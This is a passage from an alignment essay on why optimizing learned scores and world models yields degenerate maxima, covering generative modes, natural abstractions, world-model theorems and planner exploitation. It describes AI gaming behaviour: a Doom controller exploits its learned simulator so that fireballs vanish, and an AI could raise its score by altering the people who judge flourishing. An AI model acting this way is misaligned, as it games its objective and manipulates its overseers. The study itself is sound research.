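
Plain sampling failed too, because the text drifted into nonsense. At every step, tens of thousands of unsuitable words each have a tiny probability, but their combined probability is high enough that the model is bound to pick some of them over a long passage. Holtzman and colleagues proposed drawing each word only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. The resulting text was about as predictable as human writing, which regularly uses words to which a model assigns a low probability.

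*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) describes an image sampler that removes noise normally up to some point, then moves toward a highly probable picture instead of a random one. It finds the exact mode only under simplifying assumptions. Still, in a test on CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples was as probable as the sampler's picture at any noise level. When the sampler switched early, while the picture was mostly noise, it tended to produce blank images. Switching later gave cartoon drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons, and switching near the end gave blurry photographs.

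Blurring a real portrait always raised its probability, and stronger blurring raised it more. Portraits that compressed to smaller files also tended to have higher probabilities. The correlation was 97%, though six in seven of the test pictures were blurred copies, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A photograph is full of small, unpredictable details, and each of them lowers its probability, just as each of the 1,000 numbers does when it differs from zero.

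The generator's maxima have too little in them, unlike the classifier's, which had too many fox ears. If the same pattern held for human lives, the most probable case of "a good life" might be one in which nothing unexpected happens. That is uncomfortably close to the single perfect moment repeated forever that Yudkowsky warned about.

### Whether better models would have better modes

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the empty translations on the model. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, similarly blamed repetitive text on the training objective. They added a penalty for probability assigned to unwanted repetition, and people then preferred text from ordinary beam search to text from Holtzman and colleagues' sampling method. On this view, degenerate modes are errors that better training can remove.

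*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) showed that even a perfect model can have a degenerate mode. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2^100 equally good abstracts, and in a fraction ε of the training examples the abstract has been replaced by one of ten equally common bad outputs, such as an empty page. A perfect model gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2^100 and each bad output a probability of ε/10, so a bad output becomes the mode once ε exceeds about 8 × 10^−30. If one example in a trillion is bad, the mode is bad, even though sampling from the model would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion draws. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, the mode stays good until a third of the examples are bad.

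The theory predicts that modes get worse as the number of good answers grows, and Yoshida and colleagues found this pattern. LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, had an empty mode for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. Two versions trained further on instructions and full responses had empty modes for 16% and 7.7% of prompts. In one Chinese-to-English example, a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation had a probability of about 0.04%, five times that of the best translation with twelve tokens (words or pieces of words). The twelve-token translation was in good English.

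Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to twelve tokens. Nearly all of these were fluent and relevant once the length allowed a full sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne had found something similar. When they restricted exact search to translations of the same length as the human one, it scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above beam search's 37.0 on the same sentences. But when they only required a translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were close to that minimum.

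This supports Cannell's side fairly well, because excluding the empty output did not expose an endless series of other degenerate outputs, at least in short translations. But the researchers had to know which failure to exclude, and a rule about length would not catch some of LLaMA-7B's other bad modes, such as repetitions of the prompt.

For those, Yoshida and colleagues used a learned score. They trained a classifier to predict whether a reward model, which rates answers, would rate a response as good enough, and ran a beam search on

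log p(x) + log p(good | x)

which is penalized maximization with β = 1. Human raters preferred its responses to those of ordinary beam search 55.0% of the time and the ordinary ones 30.5% of the time, with the rest ties. The search kept only five candidates, however, and Stahlberg and Byrne's experience with translation is a good reason not to assume that the true maximum is as pleasant.

### Classifiers built from generative models

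A generative model can also supply the score. To classify a picture x with a diffusion model, researchers add noise to it and run the model once for each label, as if that label were correct. They then choose the label under which the model removes the noise most accurately. This approximates choosing the label y with the highest p(x | y)p(y), so the classifier has to account for the whole picture, not just the features that distinguish the labels.

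Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this on modern versions of the tank story. In the Waterbirds collection, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A standard classifier got 88.8% of ordinary test pictures right, but only 32.2% in its worst group, where bird and background disagree. The generative classifier got 96.8% and 79.4%. It also did better than the standard classifier under changed conditions on four other collections, though its ordinary accuracy was lower on two of them. On photographs of faces sorted by hair color, the difference was small, 91.2% compared with the standard classifier's 92.4%. On online comments sorted by toxicity, the generative classifier got 61.4% right in the worst group, compared with 53.3% for the standard one, but its ordinary accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6%.

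Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what each classifier still has to learn once it can sort most training pictures correctly by their backgrounds. The standard classifier's error on those pictures is then almost zero, so there is little pressure for it to learn about birds, while a generative classifier still has to predict the bird.

One of their control experiments matters more for the comparison with AI values than the main results. They trained the same kind of network on the toxic comments in three ways. When trained only to output the label, it classified 35.7% of the worst group correctly. When also trained to predict the text, but still classifying through the label output, it got 35.4%. When it instead chose the label that best predicted the text, it got 61.4%. Learning to predict the text therefore improved accuracy on the worst group only when the network used those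 predictions to classify. Similarly, an AI might have an excellent world model and still act on a score that uses shortcuts, if the score is a separate output trained on labeled examples.

The generative method's advantage also depends on the data. In a simplified setting with synthetic data, Li and colleagues made the feature that truly defines the class vary more from case to case, and the generative method became worse than the discriminative one in both ordinary and changed conditions. Flourishing lives plausibly vary more than water birds do, so the advantage may not carry over to them.

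Generative classifiers resemble people in some other ways. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. When people choose either the shape or the texture, they choose the shape 96% of the time. A classifier built from the diffusion model Imagen did so 99% of the time, and a standard network, ResNet-50, only 21%. Some of this difference comes from the noise used in diffusion training, because training ResNet-50 with the same kind of noise raised its figure to 57%. But noise can't explain everything, since Parti, a generator that doesn't use diffusion, reached 92%. Size also helps. A very large discriminative model reached 87%, and it was more accurate than Imagen on distorted pictures, at 80% against 71%.

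The results under deliberate attack are less encouraging. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested several classifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using attacks that changed each color value by up to 8/255 of its range.

| Classifier | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Three earlier generative or partly generative classifiers | 92.9–95.9% | 0–8.2% |
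| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% |
| Diffusion classifier that first makes the picture more probable | 89.9% | 75.7% |
| Best adversarially trained classifier | 93.4% | 70.9% |

Chen and colleagues also calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would score 100%. This is less impressive than it sounds because their ideal model is fitted to both the training and test pictures, so it already contains the original of every altered picture, with the right label.

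Later attacks give some reason to doubt the 75.7%. They target purification, in which a diffusion model cleans a picture before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports 35.48% accuracy for one such defense, compared with 67.65% under an earlier attack. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purifiers fell to 0.0% under an attack whose changes resemble natural variation in images. These attacks were on purifiers rather than diffusion classifiers, but Chen and colleagues describe their own extra step as a form of purification, and that step supplied more than half of the 75.7%. The top models in public robustness rankings still rely on adversarial training, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026).

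Even a perfect generative classifier would have absurd maxima, though, because its output is still p(c | x). If it learned the earlier example's two bell curves exactly, it would compute the same log-odds, 2x, as the discriminative classifier, and a search for the best "plus" would still increase x without limit. Training to predict improves the classifier's ordinary judgments. A term for how probable x is overall would keep the search bounded, but the classifier has divided that term out.

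### Turning up the weight on the score

Guided generation puts this term back. At each step of removing noise, an unguided diffusion model moves the picture roughly in the direction that makes it more probable. With guidance, the direction is

∇log p(x) + w ∇log p(c | x)

where w is the weight on the score. At w = 1 this amounts to sampling ordinary examples of c. At higher weights, it roughly means sampling in proportion to p(x) p(c | x)^w, which favors pictures that are unusually clear cases.

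With the two bell curves, the most favored "plus" is at x = 1 when w = 1, which is the center of the class. It moves to about 1.6 when w = 10, to 2.5 when w = 100 and to 3.4 when w = 1,000. The pull toward typical values keeps the favored point finite, and the point moves outward only slowly as w grows. This slow movement depends on the score having a ceiling, because log p(c | x) can barely rise once the classifier is nearly certain. If the score is instead the log-odds 2x, which has no ceiling, the favored point is already at 21 when w = 10. Many learned scores of quality have no natural ceiling either.

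Text-to-image generators behave similarly. With a low weight, the pictures are varied but may ignore part of the request. A moderate weight makes them follow the request more closely, but too high a weight makes the colors garish, the contrast harsh and the pictures more alike. Cannell noted that diffusion-based planners also produce higher-scoring but less realistic plans as the weight rises.

Guidance usually avoids the blank pictures that Karczewski and colleagues found, because it still draws samples. Gao compared it to training a language model for high scores with a penalty for drifting from its original distribution of text. For a system that produces outputs with probabilities q, this means maximizing

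average of s(x) under q − β KL(q ‖ p)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. Written out, it is the average of s(x) + β log p(x), which is the penalized score from before, plus β times the entropy of q, which measures how varied the outputs are. The best q is proportional to p(x) e^(s(x)/β). The entropy term is what keeps the system from settling on one highly probable and empty output.

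Karczewski and colleagues quote a view that guidance works because it avoids improbable pictures, and add that a good generator must also avoid the most probable ones. But an output can be about as probable as a typical sample without being typical. Among the 1,000 normal numbers, a list with 31.6 in first place and zeros everywhere else has the typical density, yet no sample will ever look like that, because its first number is more than thirty standard deviations out. A search that is only required to match the typical probability can find such exceptions.

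### What staying typical costs

Gao's main objection was that this kind of restraint gives up quality for typicality. That is mostly harmless with faces, because a good picture of a face is also a typical one. But Gao thought most good futures would look strange to us now, so a system restricted to familiar futures could not reach them.

The penalty lowers the score of strange outcomes but doesn't forbid them. If the original model would produce a certain kind of outcome with probability π, a system that produces only that kind loses β log(1/π) points of score. The loss is 13.8β for an outcome with a chance of one in a million, and 230β for one with a chance of one in 10^100. A good enough future could be worth that loss. But the penalty is the same for a wonderful future and for an equally improbable, worthless one that the score overrates. Any β low enough to allow the first also allows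 the second, and the choice between them then depends only on the score. Gao seems to be right on this point, and better prediction doesn't change it.

How often the loss will be large is less clear, because a model can assign a fairly high probability to an unfamiliar whole made of familiar parts. Jaini and colleagues point out that image generators can easily produce cows on beaches or a dog house made of sushi. A good future might be strange in that way, with people, friendships and work that we would recognize in a setting nobody has seen. Yet the same generators struggled to produce an upside-down dog, which is a fairly ordinary idea. Karczewski and colleagues' cartoons show the opposite problem, since the model assigned them high probability although its training data contained nothing like them.

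Gao proposed testing this by training a diffusion model on every kind of picture except those with faces, then using a classifier that can recognize faces to guide it toward one. He predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get, and that the results would tend to be weird and nightmarish. If the model produced ordinary faces, it would mean that a score can guide a model well beyond its training data while its output stays realistic, and the objection would be much weaker.

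Cannell answered that an AI would keep retraining its model on the results of its own plans, so new kinds of outcome would gradually become familiar. He noted that people manage to plan for strange futures without much difficulty. Retraining would reduce the penalty for novelty. But the typicality term protects against errors in the score only because it has an independent source, the world as it was before the AI began to change it. If a mistaken score leads the AI to produce hollow imitations of people, and the model then trains on a world full of them, hollow imitations become typical too.

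## How the concept of a person differs inside a world model

A penalty for untypical outcomes limits the effects of a faulty score but doesn't correct it. Hibbard's 2003 reply to Yudkowsky suggested a more direct remedy, which is to derive the score from a model of how the world works. Such a score may have fewer faults because the model represents a person as more than a face and a voice.

Calling a system a "world model" doesn't guarantee that it has a concept of a person. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. Whether the model has a variable for "person", and how much it predicts from that variable, matters more here than the name.

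### One variable, many predictions

Suppose a photograph shows a woman sitting by a window. She could be a living person, a very good mannequin, or part of a film playing on a large screen. If the pixels are the same, a perceptual classifier has to give all three the same "person" score. A world model also has to predict what would happen next, and its predictions differ:

| What someone does | Mannequin | Film of a person | Living person |
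|---|---|---|---|
| Walks around behind it | Sees its back | Sees the back of a screen | Sees her back |
| Asks an unexpected question | Gets no answer | Gets whatever was recorded | Usually gets a fitting answer |
| Returns a week later and mentions the question | Gets no answer | Gets the same recording | Often finds that she remembers |
| Withholds food for a day | Changes nothing | Changes nothing | Makes her hungry and tired |
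| Brings in a flu virus | Changes nothing | Changes nothing | May make her ill, and then her friends |
| Cuts the power | Changes nothing | Ends the film | Leaves her sitting in the dark |

The model can derive every row from one variable that represents what kind of thing is there. Without that variable, it would have to learn separately that things that answer questions also get hungry, and that things that get hungry can catch flu.

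The same variable lets the model combine evidence. Suppose a film and a living person are equally likely at first, a living person gives a fitting answer 90% of the time, and a film seems to give one 0.1% of the time by luck. One fitting answer makes a person 900 times as likely as a film. If a film's luck with one question doesn't affect its luck with the next, a second fitting answer makes a person 810,000 times as likely.

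A counterfeit therefore has to pass many tests at once. A loudspeaker would let the mannequin answer questions, but the mannequin still wouldn't catch flu. Anyone who kept adding mechanisms until the mannequin met every prediction about a person would end up with something very like a person. This is the main reason to expect the best examples of a world-model concept to be less strange than the best examples of a classifier's concept. An AI that built the mannequin itself would be even harder to fool, because its model would have predicted that the answers would come from plastic and a loudspeaker.

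But the advantage only extends to predictions the model was trained to get right. If a model was trained only to predict the next few seconds of video, distinguishing a mannequin from someone asleep would do little to improve its predictions.

### Natural abstractions

An AI might predict the same things we do using quite different variables. Wentworth warned in a comment on Grace's earlier post that human and machine ideas of similarity might differ. But he has also developed the influential "natural abstraction hypothesis", which is that many kinds of minds will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, including most human ones.

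In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, Wentworth explained that the concepts he calls natural abstractions mostly summarize the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a woman's hand makes no predictable difference to a friend across town, because noise wipes out that information on the way. Her promise to visit on Sunday does make a difference. Any mind with limited memory that wants to predict the friend's Sunday would do better to track the promise and ignore the molecules.

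Wentworth also pointed to how children learn words. Yudkowsky had counted the possible rules for "smile" to show how little a few labeled pictures narrow them down. Wentworth used a similar count for "apple" and drew nearly the opposite lesson. Someone who treated every possible rule as equally plausible would need something like 2^1,000,000 labeled pictures, but a baby needs one or two. The baby must therefore have ruled out most of the possible meanings before hearing the word, by noticing which things in the world belong together.

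Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave conditions under which one mind's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two separate regions of gas in a container. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
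- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region. Once you know the temperature, knowing how the molecules move in one region barely helps you predict how they move in the other. In the approximate version of redundancy, the entropies H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), which measure the remaining uncertainty about Λ in bits, need only be below some small ε.

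Now suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, even if Bob's is not natural. Because Bob's latent satisfies mediation, it must contain everything the two parts have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since each part alone reveals it.

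No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once you know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be computable from X₁ alone and, by the same argument, from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

A natural latent doesn't always exist, and it isn't obvious that a person is one. Let X₁ be everything people observe of a woman on Monday, and X₂ everything they observe on Friday. Either day would probably reveal her language, her rough state of health and much of her temperament. But a memory that comes up only on Monday and a private grief she never mentions both fail redundancy. The theorem gives the best guarantee for the parts of a person that show up repeatedly, but people care about much more than those parts.

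The approximate version has another weakness here, because entropy is an average. Suppose Alice's latent is a yes-or-no variable, such as "this is a person", and Bob's latent matches it in all but one case in a trillion. Alice's latent then has an entropy of at most about 4 × 10^−11 bits given Bob's, which is almost perfect translation. But a search for the highest-scoring case could still end up at the exception, as it did with image classifiers.

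### The argument for alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth used natural abstractions to argue that an AI might end up with human values without anyone solving the problem of how to specify them. He started from a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. Such a model contains all the information about their values, but nobody could point to the part that represents them. Predictive power is therefore not enough, because the concept also has to have a simple location in the model.

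A simulation of every molecule in a forest has no single part that represents "tree." But many networks trained to predict do represent "tree" with a single unit or direction in their internal activity. Wentworth thought this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, and that "human" is one too. Human values would then be one component of the information about humans, much as branching patterns are one component of the information about trees. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would contain human values in some simple form.

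The next step is to train such a system on human feedback. The feedback only approximates what people want, but the easiest way for the system to fit it may be to use the concept of human values it already has. This requires feedback that is accurate enough to point to the right concept, but too noisy for the system to do better by modeling how people produced it. Wentworth acknowledged that no feedback may meet both conditions, and gave this step a 10–20% chance of working if the first succeeded. His estimates for the two steps multiply to 7–14%, and he put the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

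Wentworth later distinguished the things people care about from human values themselves, a distinction he thought almost every reader had missed. He is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident that human values are, because cultures differ far more about values than about what counts as a tree. An AI could therefore share our concept of a person without having any simple concept of what is good for a person.

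A concept also isn't safe to maximize just because it has a simple location in the model. The inputs that most strongly activate a unit that responds to trees may be strange, as they were for the monkey neuron studied by Ponce and colleagues, unless the model also uses that unit to predict what trees do.

### What capable agents must have learned

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which variables a model contains. A separate line of work asks whether a capable agent needs a world model at all. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent that makes a decision to maximize some utility U. Someone intervenes on the environment, for example by shifting or fixing the value of a variable, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's regret δ is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy:

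δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

If the agent has zero regret under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects U. If it has a little regret, the reconstruction may omit weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to δ.

A simplified example shows how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose a treatment has a net benefit of a after one intervention and a net harm of b after another. If a patient has had the first intervention with probability p and the second otherwise, treating is worthwhile only if pa > (1 − p)b. A perfect doctor therefore starts treating once p exceeds b/(a + b), and anyone who observes that threshold can work out the ratio of a to b. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such thresholds to recover the whole model.

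The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and its decision must not change the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. The second assumption excludes most of what we would want an agent to do, but Richens and Everitt think they can remove it. The theorem also has exceptions for environments with very finely tuned numbers.

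The theorem is less reassuring about Yudkowsky's smiles example than it seems, because a better causal model also gives an agent more ways to produce smiles without happiness. If an agent's utility depends only on smiles, the theorem covers whatever causes smiles, so a robust agent has to learn about the moods behind them. It also has to learn that wires in the face would produce the same result.

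Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, removed the restriction on actions and considered agents that pursue a sequence of up to n subgoals. Let P be the probability that an action leads from one state of the world to another. If the agent reaches every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, its choices determine an estimate P̂ of this probability, with

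|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues, since that shows which one is more likely to succeed. With n = 51 and a perfect agent, the estimated probability of an event that happens half the time is off by at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the estimate is off by at most 0.14. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the estimates were accurate on average even though the agents completely failed at some goals.

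The bound is much looser for rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the same perfect agent could be wrong by 0.0002, which is 200 times the true probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that only better agents, or agents that pursue longer goals, need to learn such events. They also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model.

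Their proof requires the agent to see the full state of an environment with finitely many states and fixed laws. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state, and to somewhat less general agents. Seeing only part of the state is closer to how an agent observes people, whose thoughts it can't see directly.

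These theorems show that someone could calculate the right probabilities from a capable agent's behavior, but not that the agent has a variable for "person". The same calculation would work for an agent that simulated every molecule and had no such variable. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent can reach all its goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, it might know that smiles and good moods occur together, and how both respond to its actions, without knowing which one causes the other.

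### Boards, streets and orbits

Researchers have looked for world models in small networks trained on worlds simple enough to describe completely. An early success was Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Richens and Everitt describe how the network developed an internal representation of the board, although it had only seen lists of moves. When researchers edited this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when that board could not have come up in training.

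*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that correct next moves are weak evidence of a world model. Its example is a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

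They then trained networks to predict the next turn of taxi rides through Manhattan, given only the start, the destination and the turns so far. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But when the researchers forced it to take its least preferred legal turn at 1% of steps, only 66% of its routes were valid, and at 10% of steps, 6% were. A network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half its turns were forced. However, the map the researchers drew from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

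Performance also depended on training data in Othello. A network trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games reach only a small part of the possible board positions, just as shortest routes cover only a small part of the possible routes through a city. The written record of human life is far broader than either, but it still mostly covers situations people have already been in.

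Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its outputs implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of solar systems.

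Two papers from 2026 make these failures look less fundamental. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the orbit network received positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this badly, so a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in its internal representation. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training.

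The world model the network then learned depended on how much of the past it was given. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only the immediate past, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did. Both methods predict the path of an undisturbed planet well, but the ellipse does so without causal grounding. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, the old ellipse would be wrong, while someone using forces could add the star's pull and keep predicting.

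Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the taxi network trained on random wandering. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activity to "move" the taxi to another intersection next to its destination, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new location. The network therefore had a faithful map and used it. The networks trained on shortest routes had much poorer maps.

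The wandering network went wrong because it misidentified its current intersection. It stored thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, much like the crowding that Gorton and Lewis blame for adversarial examples. On long rides that were still far from their destination, the signal for the true intersection weakened and another could replace it. These situations made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

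I think this is the most relevant result for the concept of a person, though it comes from a tiny world with fixed rules.

A system could have an accurate concept of a person and still misapply it in circumstances that were rare in its training. An AI that is rearranging the world would constantly produce such circumstances.

### Which counterfeits causal grounding excludes

If an AI's score depends on a causally grounded variable for "person", most of the classifier's degenerate maxima no longer score well. Static can't answer questions, a sign that reads "person" can't get hungry, and a field of molecular smiley-faces meets none of the criteria in the table. Hibbard was right about these cases, provided that the AI's values use this variable and not a separate face detector. Li and colleagues' experiment with toxic comments showed how easily such a variable and a separate detector can diverge.

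Causal grounding doesn't exclude anything that does what a person does. The people with permanently wired smiles in *Magical Categories* are real people, who would remember, fall ill and, if they could still speak, answer questions. Causal grounding also can't separate two things if the difference between them affects no prediction. If a machine could behave exactly like a person without feeling anything, a model that only had to predict behavior would not need to distinguish it from a person. More accurate prediction can't settle whether such a machine, or some other borderline case, should count as a person.

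### Why "flourishing" is harder than "person"

If a world model mistakes a mannequin for a person, it will eventually make a wrong prediction, which can correct the mistake. But observations can correct its concept of flourishing only indirectly, because that concept is evaluative. The model could predict everything a person says, does and feels, and still mistake a comfortable but empty life for a flourishing one.

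The word does have some predictive content. Illness makes it harder to work and see friends, and loneliness can damage health, so a world model might well have a variable for how well someone's life is going overall. No single mechanism produces health, friendship, achievement and pleasure together, though. They tend to occur together in people's lives now, but a powerful enough AI could supply some of them without the rest. For example, a drug might give people energy, long lives and complete satisfaction while they stopped caring about one another.

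People also disagree about what flourishing is. A monk and an entrepreneur could agree on every fact about a life and still disagree about whether it went well. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that if people who use a word keep confusing one another because each has a slightly different concept, the word probably has no natural abstraction behind it. "Flourishing" only partly fits this description, since nearly everyone agrees that starving people are not flourishing. People disagree most about which lives are best, and a system that maximizes the concept has to choose among those lives.

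A world model could avoid choosing one definition of flourishing by predicting what each person would call flourishing. That is an ordinary factual question, and current language models already predict the answers fairly well. But an AI that valued those judgments could raise its score by changing the people who make them. This objection led Hibbard to withdraw his own proposal.

Ronny Fernandez's objection to Grace, that people judge faces far better than they judge whole worlds, is strongest here. Failed predictions can correct some of the mistakes that human trainers miss in an AI's concept of a person. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has considered "flourishing" as a concept for an AI to value, but human judgment is almost the only way to correct mistakes in that concept, and it is least reliable for worlds that nobody has lived in.

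## What happens when a planner searches a learned world model

A world model only makes predictions. To act on them, an AI also needs a planner, a procedure that searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome. This search may end at actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly, just as gradient ascent on an image classifier's score may end at an image the classifier gets wrong.

### Propose, predict, score, choose

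A planner that uses a learned model repeats four steps:

1. It proposes many sequences of actions.
2. The world model predicts the outcome of each sequence.
3. A score measures how good each predicted outcome is.
4. The planner keeps the highest-scoring sequences and bases its next proposals on them.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a common search method called the cross-entropy method. It tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, and draws each new batch from a distribution fitted to the best 30 of the previous one. After the last round, the agent carries out the resulting plan.

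The planner searches for the plan a with the highest score s(f(a)), where f(a) is the outcome the world model predicts for a, and s is the function that scores that outcome. This estimate can be wrong because f predicts the wrong outcome, or because s gives the predicted outcome the wrong score. For a simple goal, people can write s by hand. For something like "flourishing", s would probably have to be a grader, a learned function that scores plans or outcomes so that another process can select the highest-scoring one.

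### Why the winning plan disappoints

A plan can get a high estimate because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The planner chooses plans by their estimates alone, so it selects for both quality and overestimation.

Suppose a planner has a million plans to choose from. Each has a true value V and an estimation error X, which are independent and both standard normal, and the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, U = V + X. The largest of a million standard normal numbers is about 4.86 on average. The estimates are √2 times as spread out, so the chosen plan's estimate is about 4.86 × 1.41 ≈ 6.9. Because V and X have the same distribution, each supplies half of that on average, so the chosen plan's expected true value is about 3.4.

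The errors average zero across all million estimates, so the model isn't biased. Selection alone produces the overestimate. The planner could correct its expectations by halving every estimate, but it would still choose the same plan because the ranking wouldn't change.

The search was still well worth doing, since a random plan has an expected value of zero and even the best of the million is worth only about 4.9. With a billion plans, the winner's estimate rises to about 8.6 and its expected true value to about 4.3. Under these assumptions, a longer search finds a better plan, even though it also widens the gap between the plan's estimate and its expected true value.

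### When selection gains nothing

This good result depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose the errors instead follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its curve is also bell-shaped, and 95% of the errors lie between −3.2 and 3.2, but extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The largest of a million errors is typically above 100. The planner then almost always picks a plan with a huge error, and the expected true value of its pick is only about 0.03. With normal errors of the same variance, it would be 2.4.

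Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. An error X is heavy-tailed if e^(cx) P(X > x) grows without limit for every c > 0, so that extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold t rises,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

so plans with enormous estimates are no better on average than plans picked at random. If the errors are independent and thin out fast enough, as normal errors do, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit instead.

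Heavy-tailed errors also make the typicality penalty ineffective, because a system can get an arbitrarily high average score by very rarely producing a hugely overrated output, while hardly departing from its usual behavior.

Light-tailed errors can still mislead a planner if they depend on the plans' true values. In an example based on one by Kwa and colleagues, the model makes errors only on mediocre plans, those with true values between −1 and 1, and these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Among a million plans, the one with the highest estimate is then almost certainly a mediocre plan that the model overrates, even though the best plan has a true value of nearly 5 and the model rates it correctly.

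Kwa and colleagues found that the language reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they expect real errors to depend on true value. That seems likely for world models too. A model is usually least accurate about plans unlike those it trained on, and a long search can move far from the training data. The arithmetic with normally distributed errors shows that selection needn't be ruinous, but it probably understates the danger when the planner is powerful.

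### A simulated game without fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. The world model learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. A small controller then learned to survive in the game the model generated, and Ha and Schmidhuber tested it in the real game.

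In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some episodes. It could also move in ways that made a fireball disappear as it started to form, but neither trick works in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. They trained a controller at each setting and got these average scores:

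| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with almost perfect scores inside the model had learned nothing useful. More randomness made the model harder to exploit, but it helped only up to a point. The controller trained with randomness set to 1.30 scored lower in the real game than the one trained at 1.15, though its scores also varied less.

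In the top row, at a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The model almost always predicted the most probable next event, which was not a fireball. This is the problem with modes again, and the controller didn't need to search for it, so the row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it appears. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that an optimizer can find a model's mistakes, although the controller had an unusual advantage there because it could read the model's internal state.

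### When more planning makes the plan worse

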